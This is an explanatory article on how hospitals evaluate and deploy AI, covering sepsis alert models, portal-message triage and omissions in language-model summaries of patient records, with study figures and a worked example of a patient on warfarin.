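Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. They took 77,582 stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and progressively removed the later scores:

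| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than picking patients at random, which would also be right about 5% of the time.

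The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. This evaluation is somewhat harsh on the model, since a doctor who orders a lactate test may have only a vague worry and could still benefit from a warning. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published positive results for patients.

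Of the 1,000 patients above, the lower threshold correctly identified 40. If doctors had already begun treating 30 of them, staff would learn something new from only ten alerts, and the other 125 would be either false or late.

Alerts timed against the formal criteria for sepsis may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition on which many models are trained. A model that gives four hours' warning of Sepsis-3 would therefore alert these clinicians about three hours after they wanted to treat. But all eight patients had sepsis, and clinicians might wait longer on a ward where most patients don't have it.

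The AUC does not show this delay. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* compared two models with AUCs of 0.950 and 0.949 on the same patients. The second model triggered later than the first, and later than NEWS2, a simple vital-signs score with a much lower AUC. A buyer should therefore ask how many alerts come before the first treatment order, and by how long.

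It also helps to count separately the patients whose condition staff had not yet suspected. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* reports that a model run when patients arrive identified 97.5% of sepsis cases in which staff had started screening for it at triage and 76% of those in which they had not. The lower figure covers the cases in which an alert would give staff new information, and it is still fairly high.

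Clinicians' suspicions can be useful data when the alert goes to someone else. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes a score built on patterns in nurses' notes, because nurses watch a patient more closely when worried. A doctor on another floor might learn something from such a score, though the nurse who wrote the notes would not.

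### The second Epic model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tuned version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. For each one they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

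| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians' first order, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model had a higher AUC than the old one at every site (0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84). It also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so it largely avoids the old model's worst fault.

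The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. The score is also not a probability, so 37 doesn't mean a 37% risk.

The last row of the table shows the patients these figures leave out. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model detected 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of the total. Faster laboratory results would give it a chance to detect more of the excluded patients, so the alert depends partly on the rules the laboratory's middleware uses to release results.

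Clinicians could see the alerts during this study, which may have made the model's performance look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to do both. The sepsis rate did not change after the new model came into use, so this effect was probably small. But the definition also leaves out septic patients whom nobody treated, and an alert should help those patients most.

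Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided the first problem by running its tuned version in silent mode, with the scores hidden from clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance, so two vendors' figures are comparable only if both used the same definition. Excluding scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUC under Sepsis-3, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

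The model was also more accurate in the emergency department than on the wards, and least accurate in intensive care. A hospital could reasonably set a different threshold for each setting, or switch the alert off where staff already watch every patient closely.

### Repeated alerts, muting and fatigue

Figures like "nine patients per case" count each patient once, but the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can alert staff about the same patient many times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both counts for 31,951 hospital visits at Tufts Medicine near Boston, which ran the untuned second version in silent mode. There were six false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when each prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

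Counting by patient also makes a model look better than counting by prediction does. It compares a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began with everyone else's highest score over the whole visit, but patients without sepsis typically went home after less than five hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alert. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. At the four health systems, the tuned version did better when counted by prediction, but Wong and colleagues still estimate that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that starts within 12 hours.

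Clinicians who see many false alerts tend to stop responding to any of them, a problem called alert fatigue. The usual remedy is to mute an alert for some hours after it first appears, but staff can then miss a patient who deteriorates during those hours. Suppose pain triggers a sepsis alert for the woman on warfarin at 9 am, and the doctor correctly answers that she doesn't have sepsis. Under SCREEN's rules, the software then mutes the alert until 9 pm, so it won't warn staff if she becomes septic at noon.

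At Tufts, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC by prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who become septic often trigger false alerts earlier, which then mute the later, correct ones. The drop may look worse than it is, since their analysis counts an alert nine hours before sepsis as false, even though a doctor might have found it useful. A safer rule would end the silence early if the score rises well above its level at the first alert. With SCREEN's score, the silence could end when a patient gains a third point.

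Hospitals often judge alert fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or ignore. In SCREEN, no nurse acknowledged the alert for about 27% of the patients who triggered one, and no doctor did for 28%. Clinicians may also acknowledge an alert without acting on it. Only 14% of the patients who triggered an alert had a lactate test within the next 12 hours, and 14% received intravenous fluids, although some may not have needed either.

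A high override rate can mean that clinicians are correctly dismissing false alerts. At Tufts, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, so a doctor with perfect judgement would dismiss the alert for the other 85.5%. To detect alert fatigue, a hospital must measure how often staff dismiss alerts that turn out to be right, and whether they do so more often as the number of alerts rises.

### A pop-up, a dashboard or a phone call

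An interruptive alert works even if nobody is looking for a problem, but each one takes a clinician's attention. It suits a condition in which an hour's delay matters and most alerts are right. A wrong score on a dashboard takes almost no attention, so the hospital can show scores for every patient without setting a threshold. However, a score helps only if someone looks at it. If the ward team checks the dashboard at 8 am and 8 pm, a patient who deteriorates at 9 am may wait 11 hours.

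A central team can filter alerts before they reach the ward. If a nurse in a control room spends five minutes on the record of each of the 135 patients flagged at the lower threshold, the review takes about 11 hours. If the nurse dismisses 70 of the 95 false alerts and wrongly dismisses four of the 40 true ones, the ward receives 61 calls, 36 of them right. The higher threshold also produces about 60 alerts, but only 30 of them are right. The central review therefore finds six more patients, but it takes 11 hours of a nurse's time and delays each call by at least five minutes. The nurse also can't see the patients, and someone whose record looks normal may look very ill in bed.

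SCREEN combined pop-ups, a mobile message and a dashboard that showed managers the response times, so it can't show which of them mattered. The route can vary with the score. A hospital could show all scores on a dashboard, have a central nurse review the moderately high ones, and interrupt ward staff only for the highest.

Information shown beside the score also affects whom clinicians see first. In interviews about prototype displays, doctors and nurses with critical care experience found an early-warning score most useful on a list of patients, for deciding who was sick. They also wanted to see whether the score was rising or falling. One clinician would give less attention to a high score that was falling than to a high score that was rising. This makes sense if treatment is working, but a patient whose score has fallen from 90 to 80 may still be in more danger than one whose score has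 risen from 10 to 20, so a display should not sort by trend alone.

The clinicians also wanted to know how old the data were, and one suggested greying out laboratory results from more than 24 hours ago. A score can look current even when its inputs are old. On a SCREEN ward, a score calculated at noon might combine a blood pressure from 8 am with a level of consciousness from 1 am. Clinicians wanted the trend to cover about three days in intensive care and less in an emergency department. The designers had also tried a graph in which a comet's tail showed the range and age of recent values, but clinicians disliked it. Many cared more about what they could treat than about how the software had calculated the score. A patient's age, for example, may account for most of a score but can't be treated. These were opinions about mock-ups, so they can't show whether a display improves care.

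### What happened to patients

Most research on these alerts measures only their accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies and found that only three measured what happened to care or patients after the alert went live.

Two randomised trials in emergency departments found faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 sepsis patients, which tested a flag in the record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and message, compared with 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the flagged group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The pharmacist may have contributed as much as the flag, since a pharmacist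 can prepare and deliver the drug.

In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, the alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The hospital was already quick, so there was less delay for the alert to remove.

SCREEN was much larger, with 60,055 admissions, and measured deaths. The hospitals switched on the alert in five wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had it. In the raw figures, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with the alert and 3.1% on wards without it. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), or about one fewer death per 206 patients.

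The adjustment is reasonable because wards had the alert mainly in the later months, when more patients had Covid-19 (11.8% compared with 5.2%). But the estimated benefit depends entirely on how well the statistical model separated the alert's effect from the pandemic's. With the alert, fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, but more began dialysis, had a cardiac arrest call or caught *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. SCREEN is the best evidence that a simple ward alert can save lives, and a hospital that copies the alert should count antibiotic use and *C. difficile* infections as well as deaths.

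Earlier trials had weaker results. Arabi and colleagues cite two intensive care trials, with 442 and 417 patients, in which sepsis alerts made no difference to treatment times or deaths. They also cite trials of alerts for general deterioration, in which outcomes did not differ significantly. A third intensive care trial compared a standard alert with one that added machine learning, and patients in the machine learning group went home sooner and died less often.

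Studies without randomisation report larger effects. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* summarises work by Boussina and colleagues, who found that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced an alert for nurses. Such comparisons can mislead because an alert also leads staff to recognise milder cases. Suppose 15 of 100 patients with recognised sepsis die. If the alert adds 20 mild cases, one of whom dies, the death rate falls from 15% to 13.3% even though the alert has saved nobody. Boussina and colleagues also found less organ damage and more complete treatment, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

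TREWS, another machine learning alert, ran at five hospitals and monitored more than 590,000 patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not. Both groups had alerts, and clinicians may respond faster to typical sepsis than to a confusing illness that is more likely to be fatal anyway, so the difference probably overstates the alert's effect. The result still suggests that a hospital gains little from alerts that nobody answers.

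### Urgent messages from patients

Patients also report symptoms through the hospital's online portal, and software can flag the messages that seem urgent. A flagged message can move up the inbox or go to a nurse. Setting the threshold and route involves the same choices as for a sepsis alert, but urgent cases are rarer and the data are the patient's own words.

Suppose a clinic receives 200 messages a day, four of them urgent, and the software has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. It flags three of the urgent messages and about ten others. A nurse can read 13 messages in well under an hour, so the clinic could lower the threshold and accept more false flags. The fourth urgent message stays in the ordinary queue behind the flagged ones. That delay hardly matters if staff clear the inbox every two hours, but if they take two days, the patient is in danger with or without the software,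 and the clinic also needs to shorten the queue.

A message's wording is a weak guide to its urgency. After going home, the woman on warfarin might write that her headache is "a bit worse" and ask whether she can take something for it. The message is calm and looks like a routine question about medicines. It is urgent because she fell and takes warfarin, but software that reads only the message doesn't have those facts. A fixed rule could help by flagging any message in which a patient with an anticoagulant on her drug list mentions a headache, a fall or bleeding.

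The flag must also reach someone who is working. If a patient writes on Saturday evening and the flag moves her message to the top of an inbox that nobody opens until Monday, she waits a day and a half. The clinic can send flagged messages to an on-call nurse at weekends, or set the portal to immediately display a message telling her to phone.

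## What an AI summary of the record leaves out

After an alert or a ranked list directs a clinician to a patient, the clinician still has to find out what has happened to them. A record can hold hundreds or thousands of notes, according to *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, so hospitals increasingly use language models to condense them. A chart summary prepares a clinician for a visit or an admission. A hospital course summary describes a single stay and is the main part of the discharge summary, which goes to the patient's next doctor.

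Researchers usually count hallucinations, inaccuracies and omissions in AI summaries. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the record supports, while an inaccuracy contradicts the record. Omissions are the hardest to notice because nothing on the screen shows that information is missing.

### How a fact gets lost on the way to the summary

An AI summary depends on which documents the software reads. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at UC San Diego of the summary tool in Epic's record system. The tool read hospital discharge summaries and notes by emergency and clinic physicians, so the summary could not include a fact recorded only by a nurse or physiotherapist. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith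 and colleagues (2026) excluded some nursing notes and records of team meetings from the input to a discharge summary tool at a group of five London hospitals, because the doctors who advised them found these less informative. That is probably true of most such notes, but a nurse's note may be the only record that a patient choked on her lunch.

The documents then have to fit into the model's input, which developers measure in tokens, or short pieces of text. The San Diego tool allowed 8,192 tokens for input and output together, roughly 6,000 words. One physician complained that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. That tool used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023, and newer models accept far more text. The London model accepted 128,000 tokens, but some patients' records were still too long, so the software split each of those records into five overlapping parts, asked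 the model to remove duplicated information from each part, and joined the results. Removing duplicates could also remove a change that looks like a repetition. If two notes are identical except that the warfarin dose rises from 3 mg to 5 mg, a model might drop the second as a duplicate.

A content filter can also block the text altogether. The London model's standard filter blocked prompts with violent language until the team changed its settings. Notes about an assault or a suicide attempt would probably trigger such a filter.

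The prompt, the written instruction to the model, determines what counts as important. Epic's tool used one fixed prompt for every department, and Kahl and colleagues think this contributed to omissions, because emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although a note the tool had read did. Duke Health in North Carolina has written separate prompts for many specialties, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A prompt for a meeting of cancer specialists should bring out the tumour's stage, but the resulting summary may leave out the patient's depression.

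Next, the model condenses the text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford's tool, MedAgentBrief, does this. The tool drafts a summary from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the remaining notes in date order, adds what the model selects as important, and tags each new statement with its source note. A final pass checks for unsupported statements and turns the tags into links. That pass can correct or remove a sentence, but it doesn't check for missing information. A fact that appears only in a note from the middle of the stay is therefore left out unless the model selects it when processing that note.

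Condensing can also change what a fact means. Doctors had switched one Stanford patient from the anticoagulant fondaparinux to another, apixaban, and a summary reported only that the patient had started apixaban. The next doctor would not learn about the earlier drug or ask whether it had failed. In San Diego, a cardiology note described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" and the summary called it "moderate". (The paper's discussion describes the swap the other way round, but the physician's comment is clear.)

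Finally, a summary puts some facts before others. MedAgentBrief starts with a one-line description, followed by a short narrative and a list of problems. In an *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, the first line describes a patient who took treatment for a chronic infection irregularly and had a substance use disorder, and only then gives the reason for his admission, bleeding and withdrawal. All of this may be accurate, but a different first line could give the reader a different impression of him. According to EHRIntelligence, Goodman and colleagues argued in a 2024 commentary that a summary's length, organisation and tone could influence a clinician's decisions, and that no comprehensive standards existed for any of them.

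### Two accurate summaries of one chart

Suppose the woman on warfarin went home after a clear head scan. Three weeks later her daughter brings her back to the emergency department because she is confused. Her record contains these entries, and two summaries include different ones:

| In the record | Where | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused since yesterday | Triage note | Yes | Yes |
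| Burning on passing urine for two days, temperature 37.8°C | Triage note | Yes | No |
| Urine test positive | Laboratory | Yes | Yes, last |
| Urinary infection with confusion last year | Old discharge summary | Yes | No |
| Takes warfarin | Drug list | Yes, late | Yes, first |
| INR 3.9 last week | Laboratory | No | Yes |
| Fell three weeks ago, head CT showed no bleeding | Discharge summary | Yes, last | Yes |
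| Headache worse since the fall | Portal message | No | Yes |
| Unsteady for a week | Physiotherapist's note | No | Yes |

The first summary reads:

> 78-year-old woman, confused since yesterday. Two days of burning on passing urine, temperature 37.8°C, urine test positive. Urinary infection with confusion last year. Takes warfarin. Head CT after a recent fall showed no bleeding.

The second reads:

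> A 78-year-old woman on warfarin has been confused since yesterday. She fell three weeks ago, and her headache has been worse since then. She has been unsteady for a week. Her INR was 3.9 last week. A head CT on the day of the fall showed no bleeding. Her urine test was positive.

A doctor who reads the first summary will probably think of a urinary infection and order antibiotics. The second suggests a slow subdural bleed and the need for an urgent scan. Such a bleed can take weeks to cause symptoms, so a clear scan on the day of the fall doesn't rule it out. The first summary calls the fall "recent", which makes that earlier scan look more reassuring than it is.

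Neither summary contains a false statement, and the woman may have both conditions. The doctor needs to know about the headache and the unsteadiness to suspect the bleed, and both symptoms come from documents that the San Diego tool would not have read.

### Why checking every sentence doesn't help

The usual way to check a summary for errors is to split it into separate claims and look for each one in the record. This doesn't detect omissions, so both summaries above would get a perfect score, as would one that contained only the woman's age.

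To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the record and check whether each important fact reached the summary. Deciding which facts are important requires clinical judgement, because a summary is meant to leave out almost everything. If a chart contains 2,000 statements and the summary contains 20, 1,980 are missing, and perhaps three of those matter.

Grolleau and colleagues made omissions easier to check by choosing the important facts in advance. For each of 30 Stanford patients, senior physicians picked three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Ten language models then voted on whether an AI summary contained each fact. The majority vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians at least as well as a single physician did. Summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from one prompt included 48% of the key facts, while those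 written using MedAgentBrief's steps included 65%.

By this measure, even the better method lost about one essential fact in three. This may slightly overstate the loss, since the physicians took the key facts from discharge summaries, where doctors may have recorded some of them for the first time. The researchers acknowledge that their measure also can't detect the loss of a fact that nobody named beforehand. If a doctor forgot to mention a pending biopsy result in the discharge summary, for example, it could not become a key fact, and nobody would notice that the software had left it out too.

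Other frameworks grade the whole text. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a questionnaire for scoring a summary's organisation, clarity, accuracy and usefulness. A hospital could use it to compare two products, but a well-organised summary that omits a headache may still score well if the grader hasn't read the chart closely. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classify errors and separately assess their potential harm. Several of these researchers work at the company Tortus AI. Kahl and colleagues cite the team's results for 450 clinical notes as a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%.

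Those rates are per fact, so they look much lower than the per-summary rates in the best-known older study. In that study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco and found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. If a summary should contain 20 facts and the model independently drops each with a probability of 3.45%, about half of all summaries will lack at least one. Anyone comparing vendors' figures therefore needs to know what each percentage counts.

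The San Francisco percentages are a poor guide to current products because the models are now several generations old, but the location of the errors is still useful to know. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient, while omissions were concentrated in the history of the complaint and the examination findings. The headache and the unsteadiness in the invented chart belong to these last two parts.

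### What Stanford's doctors found missing

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that Stanford tested MedAgentBrief on live patients for ten weeks in 2025, with eleven senior hospital doctors on one ward. Each night the software, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a new hospital course summary for each patient and emailed it to the doctor. It produced 1,274 summaries for 384 discharges. Doctors used some of the AI text in the final document for 57% of the discharges.

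The doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Most of the reported omissions were plans for stable long-term conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis, or details that the summary mentioned but did not emphasise enough.

Lost uncertainty is probably the most dangerous of these. Suppose a doctor's notes say that a shadow on a chest X-ray is probably pneumonia but could be a tumour, and the summary mentions only pneumonia. The treatment that day is the same, but weeks later the patient's own doctor sees no reason to repeat the X-ray. The Stanford researchers noted that the omissions did not change immediate management, but a discharge summary exists mainly to guide later care.

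They also noted that doctors could identify the omissions when reviewing the drafts. These doctors had treated the patients and could compare each draft with what they remembered, which a doctor who has never met the patient can't do.

The doctors rated 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators then examined it and concluded that it posed no risk. Nobody reported a risk of severe harm. These ratings suggest that dangerous drafts were probably uncommon on this ward, but there could still be rare ones, because finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year, that would be up to 600 drafts.

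The ratings may also make the software look better than it is. Doctors gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they did not use, and the unused drafts may have included some of the worst. A doctor who had forgotten a fact could not report it as missing. The ratings are also opinions about what a draft might do, because the pilot did not follow patients to see whether anyone was harmed. But doctors could edit every draft before signing it, so the final documents were probably safer than the ratings suggest.

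The doctors' average work exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although it rose for two of the ten who answered the survey. More than 65% thought the tool had saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving was at most 2.9 minutes and could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that the tool reduced mental effort rather than time. This seems plausible, but the pilot had no comparison group, and exhaustion can change over ten weeks for other reasons.

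### Unfamiliar patients at Duke

Duke's tool, Scout, answers typed requests by searching a patient's notes, results and uploaded documents. In the preprint *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested it with 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties. Each completed ten realistic tasks in random order, five with Scout and five with the record alone. None of the participants already knew the patients. A senior physician scored each piece of work from 0 to 10 without knowing whether Scout had been used.

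The average task took 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it. Perceived workload fell from 32.8 to 24.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.24). Accuracy and relevance were about the same, and the researchers could rule out a drop of more than half a point in either.

This is the best evidence that a tool of this kind can reduce omissions for clinicians who don't know the patient. But the tasks used standard templates. In one, participants prepared a case for a meeting of cancer specialists by filling in set items. An empty field shows that something is missing in a way that prose doesn't, so the result may not apply to an open request such as "summarise this patient". In the first three months of wider use at Duke, 54% of the 6,641 requests were for broad summaries and chart reviews.

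Participants also thought they had done slightly worse with Scout, although the physicians' scores showed no sign of this. The researchers suggest that people feel more confident in facts they found themselves. If so, Scout's users were more cautious than necessary in the trial, which is safer than being overconfident.

Duke opened Scout to all its trained physicians in July 2026. Duke's chief digital officer told Becker's that the trial found Scout's summaries "as good or better than our senior clinicians", but the trial didn't test this. It compared the same 20 people with and without Scout, and only seven of them were senior physicians. The scores were for work that participants had been told to verify.

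### AI drafts and doctors' own summaries

Two larger claims for AI come from studies that compared its drafts with doctors' discharge summaries. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026) followed the London hospitals' small development study and covered 1,294 stays. About half had a draft from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the rest had the original summary. Twelve doctors assessed them without knowing which were which. According to Imperial College London, the assessors would have signed 92% of the AI drafts with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the doctors' summaries.

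The reviewers had the full record, so they could look for omissions as well as false statements. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that they scored 26.2% of the AI accounts of the stay at 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the doctors' accounts. For the plan after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. The AI drafts were clearly better, but about one in four still worried a reviewer. The stays were also short, with a median of three days, and a short record contains fewer facts that a summary could omit.

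Stony Brook University Hospital in New York studied AI summaries of longer stays, of 7 to 21 days. HeadTopics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook* describes how hospital doctors and primary care physicians read both an AI summary and a human one for each of 60 patients. They preferred the AI version for 95% of the patients and found that it left out fewer details. Both kinds contained errors, and the estimated severity and likelihood of harm did not differ significantly. Sixty patients are too few to detect a difference in rare, serious harm, and many of the extra details may not have mattered much. UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* adds that the researchers still have to measure how much time the drafts save and how well they fit into daily work.

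Earlier and smaller studies were less favourable. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* covered 100 stays in San Francisco. Reviewers rated the AI and physician summaries equally good overall, but the AI summaries contained more errors. Healthcare Innovation reports that the extra errors were mainly omissions and inaccuracies, and that physicians were just as likely as the AI to write something the notes didn't support. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may have been true, because doctors know things about their patients that nobody wrote down. Any study that scores summaries against the record, including the London one, may count such knowledge as an error.

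In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, reviewers compared histories of 20 children with orthopaedic problems and preferred those written by humans, with the widest gap in the description of the accident. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* used simulated cases. In most respects, its reviewers rated documentation by clinicians working with AI highest and documentation by AI alone lowest. The studies used different models, prompts and records, so a hospital can't assume that either result will hold for its own software.

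### Who reads the summary

An AI summary that omits some facts may still be better than a hurried search of the record that misses more. Kahl and colleagues cite research showing that notes grew 60% longer in a decade and that clinicians spend a little over five minutes on a patient's chart. Nobody can read hundreds of notes in that time, so clinicians without a summary miss facts in the notes they don't open. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than 15 years of research in which human-written discharge summaries were often incomplete or late. Writing one takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026), and doctors often have several to write in a day.

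One reason for caution is that a clinician who has skimmed a chart knows they skimmed it, while a reader of a fluent summary may believe it covers everything. Another is that different doctors forget different things, but one prompt may leave out the same kind of fact for every patient. In San Diego, a summary left out a severe premenstrual disorder for which doctors had changed the patient's medication, and the reviewing physician wondered whether the model gave less weight to women's symptoms. One case isn't enough to tell, but if it did, every hospital using the same tool and prompt would probably have the same gap.

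Human review, the usual safeguard, doesn't necessarily restore what an AI summary leaves out. JUCM reports a Korean study that rated the completeness of emergency discharge notes for 50 patients on a scale from 1 to 5. Raw AI drafts scored 4.34, drafts edited by physicians 4.23, and notes written without AI 4.03. The edited drafts may have scored lower than the raw ones because physicians cut details they considered unimportant.

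The risk from an omission depends heavily on whether the reader knows the patient. A discharge draft goes first to a doctor who treated the patient and can recognise a gap. Someone reading a chart summary before a first visit has no memory of the patient to check it against, but also has the most to gain from it. Most of the studies above tested discharge documents, so they don't show that a summary for a first visit is equally safe. UCLA has registered a trial of Epic's chart summary with 284 outpatient physicians, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, but it mainly concerns the physicians' mental workload and may reveal little about omissions.

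### What source links can and can't reveal

Many tools now link each statement in a summary to the note it came from. Readers can then check a surprising claim in seconds, and developers hope the links also reduce hallucinations. But the links don't reveal omissions, because missing information has no statement to link from. In the invented chart, a reader could follow every link in the first summary, find a real entry supporting each statement, and still not learn about the headache.

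A link to a source note can hide an omission. Gao and colleagues at Duke used a language model to check Scout's claims against the record, then checked a sample by hand. For five patients, the model judged 170 of 187 claims to be supported and flagged the other 17, but people found that 11 of the flagged claims were correct. Some of the six real problems relied on an old note when a newer one contradicted it. A reader who followed the link would find a genuine note that matched the summary, with no sign that it was out of date. The researchers write that they still need to analyse errors of omission.

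Checking links also takes time. If a summary makes 20 claims and each takes 15 seconds to check, checking them all takes five minutes, about as long as clinicians now spend on the whole chart. According to its abstract, the study of verifiable summaries for patients with heart failure found that having a summary did not significantly reduce the overall time physicians took to answer questions about a chart, although frequent users of the summary did finish faster.

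Links to the source notes still help indirectly, because a reader who opens a note may notice something else in it. The software could address omissions more directly by stating which notes it read. A line at the top saying "2 of 310 notes" would warn the reader not to rely on the summary below it. The software could also use a fixed list of items for a given task and write "not found" beside any it could not fill. For a confused patient on an anticoagulant, the list might include recent falls, headache and the last INR. This works only for facts that someone thought to list, but those are often the most important ones.

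### When one summary becomes the source for the next

The San Diego tool read discharge summaries, among other documents. If software had drafted one of those summaries and left out a fact, and the doctor had missed the omission, the next summary would be based on a document that already lacked that fact. The original note would still exist, but a tool that reads only discharge summaries and clinic notes would not open it.

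Losses compound when each summary is written from the one before it. If each keeps 90% of the important facts in its source, the third keeps only 73% of those in the original record. The wording can also become more certain. A note might say that the woman's confusion was "possibly due to a urinary infection, bleed not excluded". The discharge summary shortens this to "confusion, likely urinary infection", and the next chart summary lists "urinary infection with confusion" as part of her history. Each version looks like a reasonable abbreviation of the previous one. The next time she becomes confused, that entry makes another infection seem more likely, as it did in the first summary above.

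Copies can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If the same statement appears in a discharge summary, a clinic letter and a referral, a reader or a model may count it as three independent observations when all three documents repeat one draft. A source link then leads to an earlier summary instead of the scan or the examination.

The London developers removed all discharge summaries from the text their model read because they needed them for the evaluation. A working system could use a similar rule and build each summary from original notes and results when these fit in the model's input. That may be impractical for a patient with decades of records. In that case, the record system could at least label text that software drafted, and the summary could link each fact to the first note that contains it.

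## Ranked options, preset orders and drafted replies

A doctor who has read a summary still has to decide what to do, and software can make some decisions easier than others. Suppose the doctor who sees the confused woman on warfarin opens the order screen. The hospital could offer the same tests and treatments in several ways:

| What the software shows | What the doctor must do to choose otherwise |
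|---|---|
| An alphabetical list of tests | Pick another item, or search for one that isn't listed |
| A ranked list, with a urine culture first and a head CT sixth | Read past the first few items |
| A group of orders with the culture and an antibiotic already ticked | Notice the ticks, remove them and tick the CT |
| A "urinary infection" button that places every order at once | Ignore the button and enter each order, or cancel some afterwards |
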